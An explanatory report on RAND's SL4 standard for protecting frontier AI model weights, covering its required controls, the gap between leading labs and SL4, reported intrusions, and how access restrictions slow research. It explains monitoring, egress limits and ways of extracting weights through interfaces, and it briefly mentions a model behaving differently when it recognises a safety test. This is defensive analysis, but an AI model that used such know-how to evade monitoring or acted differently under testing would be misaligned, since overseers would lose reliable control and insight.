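# Obstacles to Implementing SL4 Security in Frontier AI Labs

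## What Security Level 4 requires

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, defines five security levels for protecting the weights of advanced AI models from theft. A system at Security Level 4 (SL4) can probably stop most standard operations by leading state hacking groups. Frontier labs, the companies that develop AI models at or near the current limit of capability, have not reached SL4. Security reviews put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports*, a summary of a December 2026 Financial Times story.

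### Model weights

Weights are the numbers a model learns in training. There are sometimes trillions of them, and together they hold everything the model has learned from its data, as Sella Nevo and Dan Lahav, who co-wrote the RAND report, explained in SecurityWeek's *AI Weights*. RAND cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A rival who wanted to reproduce either model would also need the training data and the developers' accumulated technical tricks.

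A thief can skip all of that. Besides a copy of the weights, the thief needs only computing power and the model's architecture, the structure the weights fit into. RAND estimated in 2024 that the computing power to run a model costs less than half a US cent per thousand tokens (word fragments), or about 750 words. The thief may be able to work out the architecture from the weights themselves. The stolen copy then runs without the developer's monitoring or restrictions, and the developer may not notice the theft because copying a file leaves the original unchanged.

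RAND also singled out the weights because they are easier to protect than a lab's other secrets. Many staff need to know a model's architecture, and an engineer can memorize it and leave. Much training data comes from public sources. Weights fill terabytes, so exfiltration (copying data out of a system without permission) takes time and leaves traces, and most people who use a model never need to read the weights directly. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up on the know-how behind the models, draws the same contrast. A stolen weight file is usable at once, while a stolen technique helps only a thief with the data, chips and engineers to apply it. But techniques can leak in a conversation, and a lab could reach SL4 for its weights while its techniques remain much more exposed.

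The levels cover only theft, not sabotage of a model or misuse through a legitimate account. They also do not apply to models whose developers have already published the weights.

### Attackers and levels

RAND ranks attackers in five operational capacity categories, OC1 to OC5, and defines each security level by the category it can probably stop.

| Category | Typical attacker | Rough resources for one operation | Matching level |
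|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateurs | One person with limited expertise, several days, up to $1,000 | SL1 |
| OC2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | SL2 |
| OC3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an employee with access | SL3 |
| OC4 | Leading state-sponsored groups and many intelligence agencies | 100 people from several professions, a year, up to $10 million, plus state resources | SL4 |
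| OC5 | The strongest states, on their top priorities | 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge, several years, up to $1 billion | SL5 |

RAND describes an SL4 system as one that "can likely thwart most standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions". The top cyber powers can each run more than 100 operations of this size a year, so SL4 describes protection against their routine work. The handful of operations they value most belong to OC5. State resources include legal cover and the ability to intercept communications, neither of which a criminal group can simply buy.

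Because SL4 requires a lab to stop only "most" operations, a lab that meets it could still be breached by repeated attempts. If its defences stopped nine operations in ten and the attempts were independent, there would be about a 65 percent chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeded.

The categories also determine which defences belong at which level. RAND collected 38 attack vectors, or distinct ways of getting closer to the weights, and scored how feasible each was for each category of attacker against an average technology company. A score of 1 means up to a 20 percent chance of success, and a 5 means more than 80 percent. Defences against an attack start at the lowest level whose attackers score above 1. For example, bribing an employee scores 4 at OC3, so defences against it start at SL3. Getting an agent hired by the lab scores 1 up to OC3 but 3 at OC4. Eight of the attacks,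 including this one, become realistic only when the attacker is a state, and a company whose security team has only dealt with criminals may not have planned for them.

### The SL4 benchmark

RAND sets a benchmark for each level by listing the measures it estimates to be the minimum required. The lists are cumulative, so a lab at SL4 has also implemented everything listed for SL1 to SL3.

The first new measure is to keep weights only in protected set-ups that are physically separate from the lab's other systems and have a few well-defined connections to the outside. A set-up can be one server or a whole data centre. If it is a data centre, its link to the lab's own offices counts as an outside connection. The lab keeps untrusted devices out of the room and places the machines away from windows and thin walls, which defeats eavesdropping and the simplest attempts to read a computer's stray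 electromagnetic signals. Staff remove cameras, speakers and Wi-Fi modules and may seal USB ports with epoxy. Hardware also limits egress, the total data leaving the protected network. RAND suggests a limit of about 5 percent of the weights' size per year, for instance by using cables that cannot carry more, so that copying out the full weights would take about twenty years. RAND adds that the right threshold needs more research, and its experts disagreed sharply about whether such limits work at all.

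Encrypting a stored file does not protect it while a chip is using it. Confidential computing addresses this gap by using hardware to keep data encrypted or isolated during processing, even from the machine's operator. RAND sets three conditions: the protected area of the chip must resist physical attack, the key to the weights must originate there and never leave, and only code that the lab has audited and signed may run there, with no output except the model's response. RAND qualifies the requirement with "when available" because in 2024 the technology was still immature on accelerators, the chips (such as GPUs) that train and run AI models.

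Authorised users work with the model through permitted interfaces, which are narrow, monitored routes that let them use the weights without being able to copy them. At SL4, every route between the protected set-up and the outside passes through specialised hardware that cannot run arbitrary code and accepts only simple requests to run the model or, where necessary, to train it. Any change to the interface's code must wait at least 24 hours between proposal and approval. This time-buffered review prevents an intruder who has taken over several employees' computers from proposing and approving a malicious change overnight. Monitoring logs travel over one-way links to a separate network where nobody can edit them, and any activity outside a small set of understood patterns raises an alert.

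The next group of requirements covers the equipment around the weights. The lab audits the source code of all hardware in its devices; RAND called network cards and GPUs a particularly large gap. Only approved applications run on machines with access, and every piece of software needs a documented, tamper-resistant build history (Level 3 of the SLSA standard). Staff with sensitive access work on stripped-down systems such as Chromebooks, which reduces the attack surface (the points where an attacker could try to enter or extract data).

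An insider threat is the risk of harm from a person or AI agent with legitimate access. For human staff, RAND proposes two tiers of controls. Everyone with access to internal systems would be subject to controls comparable to those the US government requires for handling classified data. Staff with direct access to weights would be subject to something like the Personnel Reliability Program, which the US military uses for people who work with nuclear weapons. This tier would include some monitoring and, if possible, help from counterintelligence agencies. The lab would also vet its investors, in case one of them tries to use their influence to weaken security.

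The lab must test its security continuously. Software that the lab plants inside the protected set-up keeps trying to copy itself out, while a human team looks for more inventive ways out. The lab must also match the controls of FedRAMP High, a demanding US federal baseline for cloud services, but it does not need to obtain the certificate.

Finally, SL4 requires a security team of about 100 people, at least ten of whom have hands-on experience with state-level attacks. Some must be able to discover zero-days, software flaws that the vendor does not know about and so has not patched. RAND wants the team to have "unreasonable" power, meaning that developers, product managers and company leaders cannot overrule it to ship something faster. The team maintains four independent security layers, each of which should hold even if the other three have failed completely. Testers attack each layer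 separately and count the loss of one as a failure of the whole system. Four layers are justified because an OC4 attacker probably has several zero-days, each of which could remove a layer without warning.

### From SL3 to SL4, and on to SL5

| | SL3 | SL4 | SL5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the weights are | A few centrally managed locations on dedicated machines | Physically separate set-ups with few connections | A fully isolated network, or tamper-proof devices that cannot release the weights |
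| How users reach them | Restricted software interface | Specialised hardware | Outside connections to the isolated network only for critical production uses |
| Output limit | On some interfaces | On every connection, in hardware | At most 50 gigabytes a month from the isolated network, in any form |
| Security team | Two dozen people or 5 percent of staff, whichever is larger | About 100 people | Adds a dedicated group hunting for new flaws |
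| Independent layers | Two | Four | Eight |

SL4 differs from SL3 mainly in what the lab is willing to trust, although many SL4 requirements resemble SL3 requirements with larger numbers. At SL3, the lab can rely on a program to enforce a rule such as "no user may download the weights", but an attacker with a zero-day in the underlying operating system can disable that rule. The same attacker cannot raise the limit of a cable that is physically unable to carry more than a certain amount of data. At the critical points of an SL4 system, RAND therefore requires the assumptions on which security depends to be built into special hardware, and does not accept software assurances or general-purpose hardware.

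This is also why SL4 is hard to add late. A lab can update a program in an afternoon, but it may have to rearrange a data centre to satisfy a hardware rule. Such work is a retrofit, which means adding security to buildings, hardware or software designed and put into use without it. RAND expected SL4 to reduce productivity, convenience and efficiency significantly more than the levels below it, because staff must shrink the exposed part of the system until they can check what remains, often by hand.

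SL5 adds to SL4's requirements mathematical proof that key hardware components behave correctly, a ban on anyone working with the system alone, and protection equivalent to that for the most sensitive US government secrets. RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet protect an internet-connected model against the most capable attackers, and that the missing measures might take five years to develop and deploy. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo has since proposed a national effort to reach SL5.

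In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a preliminary draft from a non-profit task force that includes security staff from frontier labs, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) describe an SL5 network with no outside connections. The most sensitive models are held in "weight enclaves", each within a single building, and any transfer above an enclave's bandwidth limit travels on encrypted physical media. They concede that this might make training across several sites infeasible. SL4 is less strict and allows the weights to stay online behind a narrow, heavily guarded connection.

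### Five environments and the weakest copy

A lab has to meet the chosen level in several places at once. RAND lists five environments in which models need protection:

- training
- research on large trained models, such as fine-tuning (further training for a particular purpose)
- internal deployment, for the lab's own use
- public API deployment, where customers reach the model over the internet through a programming interface
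- on-premises deployment, where another organisation runs the model itself

Different uses of a model have conflicting requirements. Researchers want flexible access, API customers expect the model to be online at all hours, and an on-premises copy sits in a building the lab does not run.

The weights are identical in all five, so an attacker needs only the easiest copy to steal. A lab could gain very little from building an SL4 data centre if a researcher kept a second copy on an office server. The speaker in *Security*, a talk on the website of the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, said that labs sometimes still kept weights on researchers' own hardware and laptops, but expected the practice to become less common. A laptop copy fails even the SL2 benchmark, which allows weights only on servers. RAND therefore wants labs to centralise their copies before attempting more elaborate measures.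 At SL3 and above, several people, including a senior executive, must approve each new full copy.

### How firm the list is

RAND built the benchmark from expert judgement. Its researchers interviewed 32 people: six government security specialists, six from the security industry, fourteen senior staff of frontier AI companies (eight of them in security), four independent experts who had worked at such companies, and two specialists in insider threats. The experts scored the attacks, commented on provisional results and debated them in workshops. Most commented on only a minority of the attacks, and the published scores approximate the middle of their opinions. The lists of measures then went through further rounds of comment, and RAND compromised where the advice conflicted.

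RAND probably could not have relied on incident records instead of expert judgment. Many of the national security experts said that the great majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew about had never become public, so a count of known cases would make states look weaker than they are. But outsiders cannot check the scores that matter most for SL4, and the experts themselves agreed much less about OC4 and OC5 than about OC1 to OC3.

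The experts were split in the same way over the benchmarks. They largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 and differed mostly over details on SL3, but they disagreed about fundamentals on SL4 and SL5. At the extremes, some held that the SL3 measures were enough against every attacker, while others held that no system could ever seriously hinder an OC5 operation. The second view is less damaging to SL4 than it may seem, because SL4 is not meant to stop OC5 operations. The first challenges SL4 directly, because if it is right, the extra measures would burden labs without making them more secure. The most disputed measures were those that would hurt productivity, collaboration and culture, including deep cuts in the number of people with access to weights. Nearly all the experts agreed on the value of confidential computing and the need for modern, well-run basic security infrastructure.

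The experts also agreed more about which measures belonged on the list than about which contributed most to security, which limits what anyone can claim about a single measure. RAND defines SL4 as stopping most OC4 operations, and offers the benchmark as a guide for calibration, explicitly not as a compliance standard. A lab can still be at SL4 without one of the measures if it achieves the same protection by other means, and may fall short even if it adopts every measure but implements them badly.

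RAND warns, however, that extra strength against one kind of attack does not make up for weakness against another. For example, a perfect defence against malicious code would not stop a bribed technician. A lab therefore needs an adequate barrier on each route to the weights. The impracticality of one measure prevents a lab from reaching SL4 only if no other measure can close the same route.

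## How far the leading labs are from SL4

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security reviews had placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. A lab at SL3 can probably keep out criminal groups and industrial spies, but not the state hacking groups that SL4 is meant to stop.

### The Financial Times report

Reuters attributed the rating to two people familiar with the matter and could not verify it independently, according to its summary in The Jerusalem Post, *China-tied hackers use AI tool in CIA, FBI breaches*. Other accounts differ slightly on the rating. The Israeli news site ynet, in *חשש בארה"ב* (2026), gives level three or slightly below. Mehta (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, writes "at or below" in the article but only "below" in the summary at the top.

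Brianna Rosen, a former White House National Security Council official who has looked closely at security at OpenAI and Anthropic, gave the clearest on-the-record assessment. She said the two companies are "not even fully at Rand SL-3" (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*), a level well below what a lab needs against a state like China. "Not fully" suggests that the labs meet part of the SL3 standard, which would explain why one reader of the reviews might call them "at" SL3 and another "just below".

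Anthropic disputed the characterisation. According to Faisal, the company objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems. That is a fair reason to doubt the rating's precision, but it does not show that the rating is too low. An outside assessor may miss a control the company never described, but may also credit a written rule that nobody enforces.

The objection matters much less to whether Anthropic has reached SL4, because Anthropic has answered that question in its own publications. OpenAI has made no equally direct public statement, so the evidence about its exact position is weaker and comes mainly from the two anonymous sources and Rosen.

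### Which attackers Anthropic plans for

Anthropic describes its defences in a series of risk assessments that it publishes every three to six months. The first, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), dates from February. It sorts models into two of Anthropic's own tiers of protection, ASL-2 and ASL-3, which do not correspond to RAND's SL2 and SL3. The stricter tier, ASL-3, covered Claude Opus 4.6, the company's most capable model at the time.

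For ASL-3 models, Anthropic aimed to protect the weights against most non-state attackers, including cybercriminals, politically motivated hackers and corporate spies. It explicitly left three groups out of scope:

- state-sponsored programmes that specifically target Anthropic, for instance by compromising an insider or combining several flaws in a new way
- roughly ten non-state groups that have state-level resources or backing and can build new attacks from zero-days
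- "sophisticated insiders", meaning insiders who have lasting access to systems that process weights or can request temporary access

Stopping sophisticated insiders and states with new zero-day attacks, the company wrote, "requires security investments beyond what we've currently achieved".

The first exclusion alone rules out SL4, because an SL4 system has to stop targeted operations by state-sponsored groups. The third means that a lab is not claiming all of SL3 either, because RAND places an employee with access in OC3, the category that SL3 is supposed to withstand. Rosen's judgement is therefore consistent with what Anthropic had published ten months earlier.

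It is unclear how many people count as sophisticated insiders, whom the threat model excludes. The definition depends on access to the systems that process weights, which someone can have without permission to copy the weights. Anthropic offered Opus 4.6 through its own service and through the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Read literally, the definition could include cloud staff who administer the machines that process the weights. A narrower reading includes only people whose jobs involve working with the weights. The literal reading leaves many more people outside the threat model, including some whom Anthropic neither hired nor supervises.

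According to Faisal, Anthropic conceded in its August 2026 report that its security was not good enough for models at least as capable as Claude Opus 4, and that it still did not cover sophisticated insiders or states using new zero-day attacks. Anthropic added that no frontier developer met SL4, which it recommends for the whole industry, and that it was investing heavily to get there. Anthropic knows its own systems and gains little by criticizing them, so its admission is strong evidence about its own security. Its claim about other developers is weaker evidence, because it cannot inspect their systems and their failings make its own look more normal.

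Some of the weights to be protected belong to models that the public has never used. One is Anthropic's Model 2, which Zvi Mowshowitz discusses in a commentary on the August report (Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*). It is somewhat more capable than Mythos 5, another of the company's strongest models, and Anthropic intends to use it only internally. Keeping a model internal closes some routes to its weights, because the company doesn't have to serve it to customers, but also makes the weights a more valuable target.

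### Anthropic's controls and the SL4 benchmark

In February Anthropic also listed ten notable controls on access to weights. Five of them have fairly close counterparts in the SL4 benchmark.

| Anthropic's control, February 2026 | Counterpart in the SL4 benchmark |
|---|---|
| Network-level limits on how fast data can leave sensitive environments | Limits built into hardware on every connection; RAND suggests about 5 percent of the weights' size per year |
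| A second employee must approve access to weights | Access only through specialised hardware, with a 24-hour wait before any change to the interface's code |
| Only pre-approved software runs on employees' devices | The same rule for all machines with access, plus a tamper-resistant build history for every piece of software |
| Separation between network environments of different sensitivity | Weights in physically separate set-ups |
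| Central logs with automatic detection of unusual activity | Logs sent over one-way links to a network where nobody can edit them |

The other five controls deal mostly with stolen logins and stray copies of the weights. Staff log in with physical security keys, only approved company devices can connect to systems that hold weights, and privileged users must log in again every hour. Sensitive systems also reject requests from outside approved network locations, so a stolen login should be useless on an attacker's own computer. Storage rules prevent anyone from saving weights outside the company's security perimeter.

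These controls have much the same aims as the SL4 measures but differ mainly in what enforces them. For example, Anthropic's storage rule relies on the cloud provider's policy software. This software can stop a careless employee or a criminal with a stolen password, but RAND does not accept software assurances at the critical points of an SL4 system.

Anthropic called the ten controls "notable" rather than complete and withheld some details, so it may have stronger measures that it did not describe. It may also have added some since February. But these would have to be extensive to close the gap, and in August the company still did not claim protection against the attackers that define SL4.

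### Other developers

Other companies have mainly published targets or general commitments, which they often revise. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is the closest to RAND's scale. In the February 2025 version, the company recommended security around SL2 for models that give significant help with cyberattacks or weapons of mass destruction, SL3 for models that greatly speed up AI research, and SL4 for models that could fully automate it. Outsiders cannot tell from these recommendations which level Google has reached.

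OpenAI does not use RAND's levels in its Preparedness Framework. In the April 2025 version, it committed to a list of security controls for models rated "High" in dangerous capability. It had not yet specified controls for the next rating, "Critical", but it committed to halting further development of such models until it had. An outsider cannot convert the "High" controls into an SL number, because OpenAI lists security practices, while RAND defines each level by the attackers it should stop.

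In August 2025, xAI described its security as sufficient to prevent a motivated non-state actor from stealing its models. This scope is close to Anthropic's and also leaves out state attackers. Meta's February 2025 framework promised to protect its highest-risk models against hacking and exfiltration as far as was technically feasible and commercially practicable, a condition that sets no minimum level of protection.

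The leading Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot, have published the weights of many of their best models, so RAND's levels do not apply to those models. The levels would still matter for models that these companies keep private or have not yet released, but little is publicly known about how the companies protect such models.

The analysis *Closing the AI Security Gap* places frontier companies as a group at roughly SL3. Most of them disclose little about their security, so this placement is better evidence that none has demonstrated SL4 than that all are equally secure.

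### Known break-ins

Apart from incidents that the labs' own AI agents caused, outsiders have got into a frontier lab's systems or used its models without permission in several publicly known cases. None is a confirmed theft of weights, but they give some evidence about the defences around the weights.

*Closing the AI Security Gap* recounts that in 2023 a hacker reportedly got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and obtained private information about the company's technology. A breach of this kind exposes research techniques much more than model weights.

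In September 2026, news outlets reported another break-in at OpenAI. According to CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026), the intruders were three researchers from Hacktron, a small security firm in India. Rao (2026) notes in *AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT* that they were taking part in a bug-hunting programme. Such programmes invite outsiders to find and report flaws.

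The team had only three people, compared with the 100 RAND expects in an OC4 operation, which suggests that the defences they passed were weak. How much we can infer about the security of the weights depends on what lay between those defences and the protected machines. SL4 is designed on the assumption that attackers will sometimes take over ordinary office systems, and it requires the weights to stay safe when they do. A bug hunter normally stops after proving that a flaw exists, but a spy would use it to look for the next one.

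A similar case at Anthropic came to light in October. *AI #192* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reported that red teamers, who attack a system to test it, gained access to the company's Slack workspace through flaws in third-party products. Anthropic and OpenAI both rely heavily on Slack for internal communication. An intruder there might learn who works with the weights, what the relevant systems are called and how colleagues write to each other, which would help them impersonate an employee. Because the flaws were in other companies' software, better code at Anthropic might not have prevented the break-in.

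Mowshowitz adds that red teamers and other friendly hackers have carried out most of the important hacks so far, and expects that to change. Friendly hacks may appear to dominate partly because the hackers publish their results to earn rewards or a reputation, while intelligence services have strong reasons to keep theirs secret.

An incident in spring 2026 is more relevant to detection. A few contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw to obtain an API key, a code that gives a program access to a model. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, they used models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable. This access remained open for several weeks and included Mythos Preview for about two of them. Anthropic contained the access within 90 minutes of learning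 about it.

The contractors took no weights or customer data and did not breach the company's core networks. Using a model without permission is misuse, not theft, so the incident does not directly count against any RAND level. But Anthropic learned of it from an outside tip, after its own monitoring had missed it for weeks. An SL4 lab should notice any unusual activity near the weights without a tip. Anthropic's monitoring may well be stricter near the weights than on a contractor platform, but nobody outside the company can check.

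State attackers may be getting through stronger defences than the labs have. The New York Times reported, according to a Reuters summary in the Jerusalem Post, that hackers tied to China were suspected of breaching several US agencies, including sensitive networks used by the CIA and FBI. They reportedly used Artex, an AI-powered tool that automates attacks and lets its users move quickly from one organisation to the next. Reuters could not verify this report either, and China has denied such allegations in the past. If the report is accurate, some of the attackers SL4 is meant to stop have breached organisations with decades of experience in protecting secrets.

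The International AI Safety Report, a review by an international panel of experts, found no publicly confirmed theft of frontier weights as of December 2025, and none appears to have been confirmed since. This is only weak evidence that the defences work, because the victim of a theft may never find out or may choose not to announce it. The lack of confirmed cases is some evidence against large-scale commercial theft, since a thief who sold access to a stolen model would be easier to catch, but it is very little evidence against quiet use by a government.

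### Why a security level is hard to measure

RAND defines a security level by the attacks that would probably fail, so nobody can determine a lab's level directly from its equipment. The most direct test would be to hire a team with the resources of an OC4 attacker to attack the lab. Even a long run of failed attempts would be weaker evidence of security than it seems.

A lab would need to withstand at least five test attacks, with no failures, to show with 95 percent confidence that it stops more than half of such attacks. If each attack had an even chance of success, all five would fail only about 3 percent of the time (0.5⁵ ≈ 0.03). Five tests on the scale of an OC4 operation would cost up to $50 million and take 500 person-years. Showing that an attacker has at most a 20 percent chance of success would take fourteen failed attacks (0.8¹⁴ ≈ 0.04) and cost up to $140 million.

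The calculation also assumes that the attempts are independent and that the lab stays the same. But the lab would fix whatever the testers found and keep changing its software, so the fifth team would face a different system from the first. Private testers also cannot lawfully do everything that a state can, such as intercept phone calls or threaten an employee's relatives, and they may not know which methods states use. According to Mehta, Rosen argued that labs would benefit from access to the government's classified threat assessments. Without them, a lab may be testing itself against methods that states have already replaced with more advanced ones.

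Secrecy makes it hard for outsiders to judge more precisely how far the labs are from SL4. Anthropic removed an appendix and some details of its two-person approval rule from its February report, citing public safety. Withholding the exact workings of a defence is reasonable because an attacker could study them, but it leaves readers of the published version unable to tell whether the company has hidden a strong control or has none.

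An independent auditor could see the details without publishing them, but no accredited audit against RAND's levels exists. Anthropic has tried to align its programme broadly with SOC 2 Type 2, ISO 27001 and ISO 42001, which are general standards for security controls, information security management and AI management. A SOC 2 Type 2 auditor checks whether a company's stated controls operated properly over a period of time. That is useful, but a control can operate as stated and still fail against a zero-day. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company, could have requested an external review of the August report but had not done so.

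Full access does not guarantee a correct answer either. In August, Anthropic disclosed that for eleven months it had missed a gap in its classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). In February, it had rated the risk in the affected category, known chemical and biological weapons, as "very low but not negligible", an assessment it later revised. The filters guard against misuse and do not protect weights, but the same error could occur in weight security, where a documented control could be present in most places but missing from one.

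A correct measurement of a lab's security level can also go out of date. In 2024, RAND described attackers by their people, time and money. If AI tools now allow three people to do work that once needed thirty, a team with the same budget is more dangerous, and a lab can drop a level without changing anything. The Hacktron break-in and the reported use of Artex both suggest that AI tools are making attackers more capable, although neither shows how large the effect is.

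Even a perfectly accurate checklist would not establish a lab's security level, because a lab can complete most of it and still leave one route of attack open. A hypothetical lab might have built everything in the SL4 benchmark except the vetting programme. Its weights are in a separate data centre with hardware limits on output, and its 100-person security team maintains four independent layers. But new staff get ordinary background checks and controls against bribery, which are only good enough for SL3.

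A criminal group has little chance of getting its own agent hired by this lab, but a state can supply a qualified engineer with a convincing past and wait a year for the right vacancy, perhaps on the team that replaces faulty storage drives. Suppose an OC4 attacker has a 5 percent chance of stealing the weights over the network and a 50 percent chance of getting them out through the engineer. If the two routes are independent and the attacker tries both, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (0.95 × 0.50), or 52.5 percent. More than half of such operations would succeed, so the lab would still be at SL3.

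An auditor who counted measures would find this lab almost finished, and network testers would probably report excellent results. Halving the risk on the network route to 2.5 percent would lower the total risk only to about 51 percent. Cutting the risk from planted staff to 10 percent instead would lower it to 14.5 percent.

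## How restricting access to weights slows research

Researchers at a frontier lab work with weights all day, but few of their tasks require a person to read or copy the weights. How much SL4 slows research depends on how much of this work can go through permitted interfaces and how long people have to wait when it cannot.

### Which work needs the weights

During training, software feeds a model batches of data, measures its errors and calculates gradients, the numbers used to adjust each weight. The software has to read and rewrite the weights continually, but the engineers in charge mostly watch charts of error rates and hardware faults. Fine-tuning works in much the same way with less data. In reinforcement learning, another form of further training, the model attempts tasks and the software adjusts the weights to make successful behaviour more likely. Researchers supply the tasks and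 scoring rules and often revise both.

Evaluators test a model by sending it prompts and reading the answers, so they can do nearly all their work without seeing the weights. Interpretability researchers, who try to explain how a model produces its answers, examine its activations (the intermediate numbers it computes while processing text) and often its weights. Debugging is the hardest work to plan for, because an engineer looking for the cause of a failed run may need to inspect almost any number in the system, and often doesn't know which one until the previous check is finished.

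| Work | What people usually need | Can it go through a permitted interface? |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Charts and logs; the software handles the weights | Mostly, until something breaks |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | A way to supply data, tasks, scoring rules and settings | Yes, if the interface supports the method |
| Evaluation | Prompts and answers, sometimes the probabilities of each word | Yes |
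| Interpretability | Activations, gradients and often weights | Partly; the analysis has to run beside the model |
| Debugging | Almost anything, chosen on the spot | Only in part |

RAND noted in 2024 that many existing workflows, including popular debugging and interpretability software, give users full access to the weights. Such software violates the rules on permitted interfaces, which apply from SL3 upward. Research on small models is much less affected, because the measures for research mainly cover large trained models. A researcher could try a new training method on a small model elsewhere and need the protected set-up only for the full-scale test.

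### Permitted interfaces in practice

RAND suggests three designs for a permitted interface, and a lab's security team can reject any of them or add its own.

One option is to give researchers a fixed set of functions that the security team has certified as hard to abuse. For ordinary use, they would enter text and get back text or word probabilities. For fine-tuning, trusted researchers would get two functions. The first takes the numerical form of the input text and returns the final layer's output. The second takes gradients for the final layer and returns gradients for the input. Together they let a researcher run the model forwards and send error signals back through it without seeing the weights.

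A lab can also let researchers run any code on a server that holds the weights but releases very little data. In one example, each approved researcher has an output quota of 1 gigabyte a month.

The most flexible option is an isolated room where engineers use the weights freely on computers with no outside connections. Security checks stop anyone from carrying phones or storage devices in or out. RAND considers this promising for work that needs the most flexibility, but more expensive and harder to scale.

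Certifying a function is difficult because it can reveal the weights without copying them directly. A short script can collect all the weights by repeatedly calling a seemingly harmless function that returns one at a time. RAND gives a second example, a function that runs the model with any loss the user chooses and returns the result. The loss is normally the measure of error that training is meant to reduce, but an engineer could define it as the value of one weight, read the result, and repeat the process for every other weight.

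Even if an interpretability tool never displays weights, it can leak them in a similar way by returning unlimited raw activations. Many steps in a language model multiply a vector of activations *x* by a matrix of weights *W* to give *y* = *Wx*. If *W* has *n* columns, a user who records *x* and *y* for *n* linearly independent inputs can arrange them as the columns of matrices *X* and *Y* and calculate *W* = *YX*⁻¹. This gives the exact weights, apart from rounding errors.

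An output quota slows this kind of copying, but it also limits legitimate research. A hypothetical model with 100 layers and 10,000 activations per layer, stored at two bytes each, would produce 2 megabytes of activations per token. A monthly quota of 1 gigabyte would cover about 500 tokens, less than a page of text. Researchers would have to analyse the activations where the model runs and export only averages, charts and conclusions.

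SL4 narrows the choice further, because its specialised hardware accepts only simple requests to run or train the model. A request to run arbitrary code does not obviously count as simple, so the more flexible research would probably have to take place inside the protected set-up. A set-up the size of a data centre has plenty of room for computation, but most researchers work in offices outside it.

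### One experiment under SL4 controls

Suppose a researcher suspects that a model behaves differently when it recognises a safety test. She wants to compare its activations on test prompts and ordinary prompts. Without restrictions, she could load the model, write a short script and have a first result the same afternoon. Under RAND's measures, including those that SL4 inherits from SL3, she would go through more steps:

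1. She requests access. Nobody has permanent permission, so hers may have expired, and she must show a concrete need for anything more flexible than ordinary use of the model.
2. Security staff review the request, because nobody can carry out a sensitive action immediately. If the experiment requires a change to sensitive code, at least two people must approve it.
3. She looks for an approved tool that records activations. If the tool covers the wrong layers, someone has to change the interface's code, and the change must wait at least 24 hours.
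4. She runs the experiment. Monitoring software raises an alert about any traffic that does not match a known pattern, as a new kind of experiment may not. Someone then has to decide whether the traffic is legitimate.
5. She takes out the results through a connection with limited output. If the averages she chose turn out to hide something important, she has to go back for more.

The 24-hour wait is the only delay with a stated minimum length, and it applies only to changes in the interface's code. A researcher who can use an existing tool avoids it. The other delays depend on how quickly people respond, and RAND warns that the security review may cause a significant delay.

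Requests would probably spend much of that time in a queue. In a standard queueing model with one reviewer and random arrivals, the average time from request to decision is *s*/(1 − *u*), where *s* is the average length of a review and *u* is the share of time the reviewer is busy. If a review takes 30 minutes on average, researchers wait an average of one hour for a decision when the reviewer is busy half the time, and five hours when the reviewer is busy 90 percent of the time. A lab could therefore remove much of the delay by employing more reviewers than it needs to keep up with requests.

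Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes reviewers falling behind. By spring 2026, the company was creating reinforcement learning tasks faster than it could vet them, and a person had to settle every case that the automatic checks flagged. Some reviewers dismissed these flags as false alarms, so flawed tasks stayed in training longer than they should have. These checks concerned the quality of training, but security reviewers with too many requests for access to weights would face similar pressure, and a hasty approval could give an attacker access.

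### How much throughput falls

Let *c* be the normal time in hours for one cycle of designing, running and interpreting an experiment. If security adds *d* hours to a share *p* of the runs, the average cycle grows to *c* + *p*·*d*. The number of experiments a researcher completes, relative to before, is then:

relative throughput = *c* / (*c* + *p*·*d*)

If a run takes 48 hours and access restrictions add 24 hours to half of all runs, the average run takes 60 hours and throughput falls to 80 percent of its original level. If only one run in ten needs the extra day, throughput falls to about 95 percent. These inputs are illustrative, since no lab appears to have published its own.

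The same delay has very different effects on different kinds of work:

| Normal cycle | Relative throughput when half the runs wait an extra 24 hours |
|---|---|
| 4 hours, such as a debugging step | 25% |
| 48 hours | 80% |
| 2 weeks, such as a larger training experiment | 97% |

A fixed delay reduces throughput by a larger proportion when research is faster. If AI agents cut the 48-hour cycle to 12 hours and the waiting rules stayed the same, relative throughput would fall from 80 to 50 percent. A researcher would complete an experiment every 24 hours instead of every 60, which is two and a half times as many, compared with four times as many if there were no waits.

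The formula describes a researcher who is idle while she waits, but in practice she can work on something else and a colleague can use her chips. Suppose each 48-hour experiment takes 12 hours of her attention and 36 hours of computing. She can keep four going at once and finish one every 12 hours. If security lengthens the average cycle to 60 hours, she can maintain that rate by keeping five going, but each result arrives later and she has more experiments to keep track of.

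Researchers can't make up for delays by working in parallel when each experiment depends on the result of the last. Ten such experiments take 20 days at two days each, 25 days if half of them wait an extra day, and 30 days if all of them do. Delays slow debugging particularly badly because it usually consists of many short steps that each depend on the one before.

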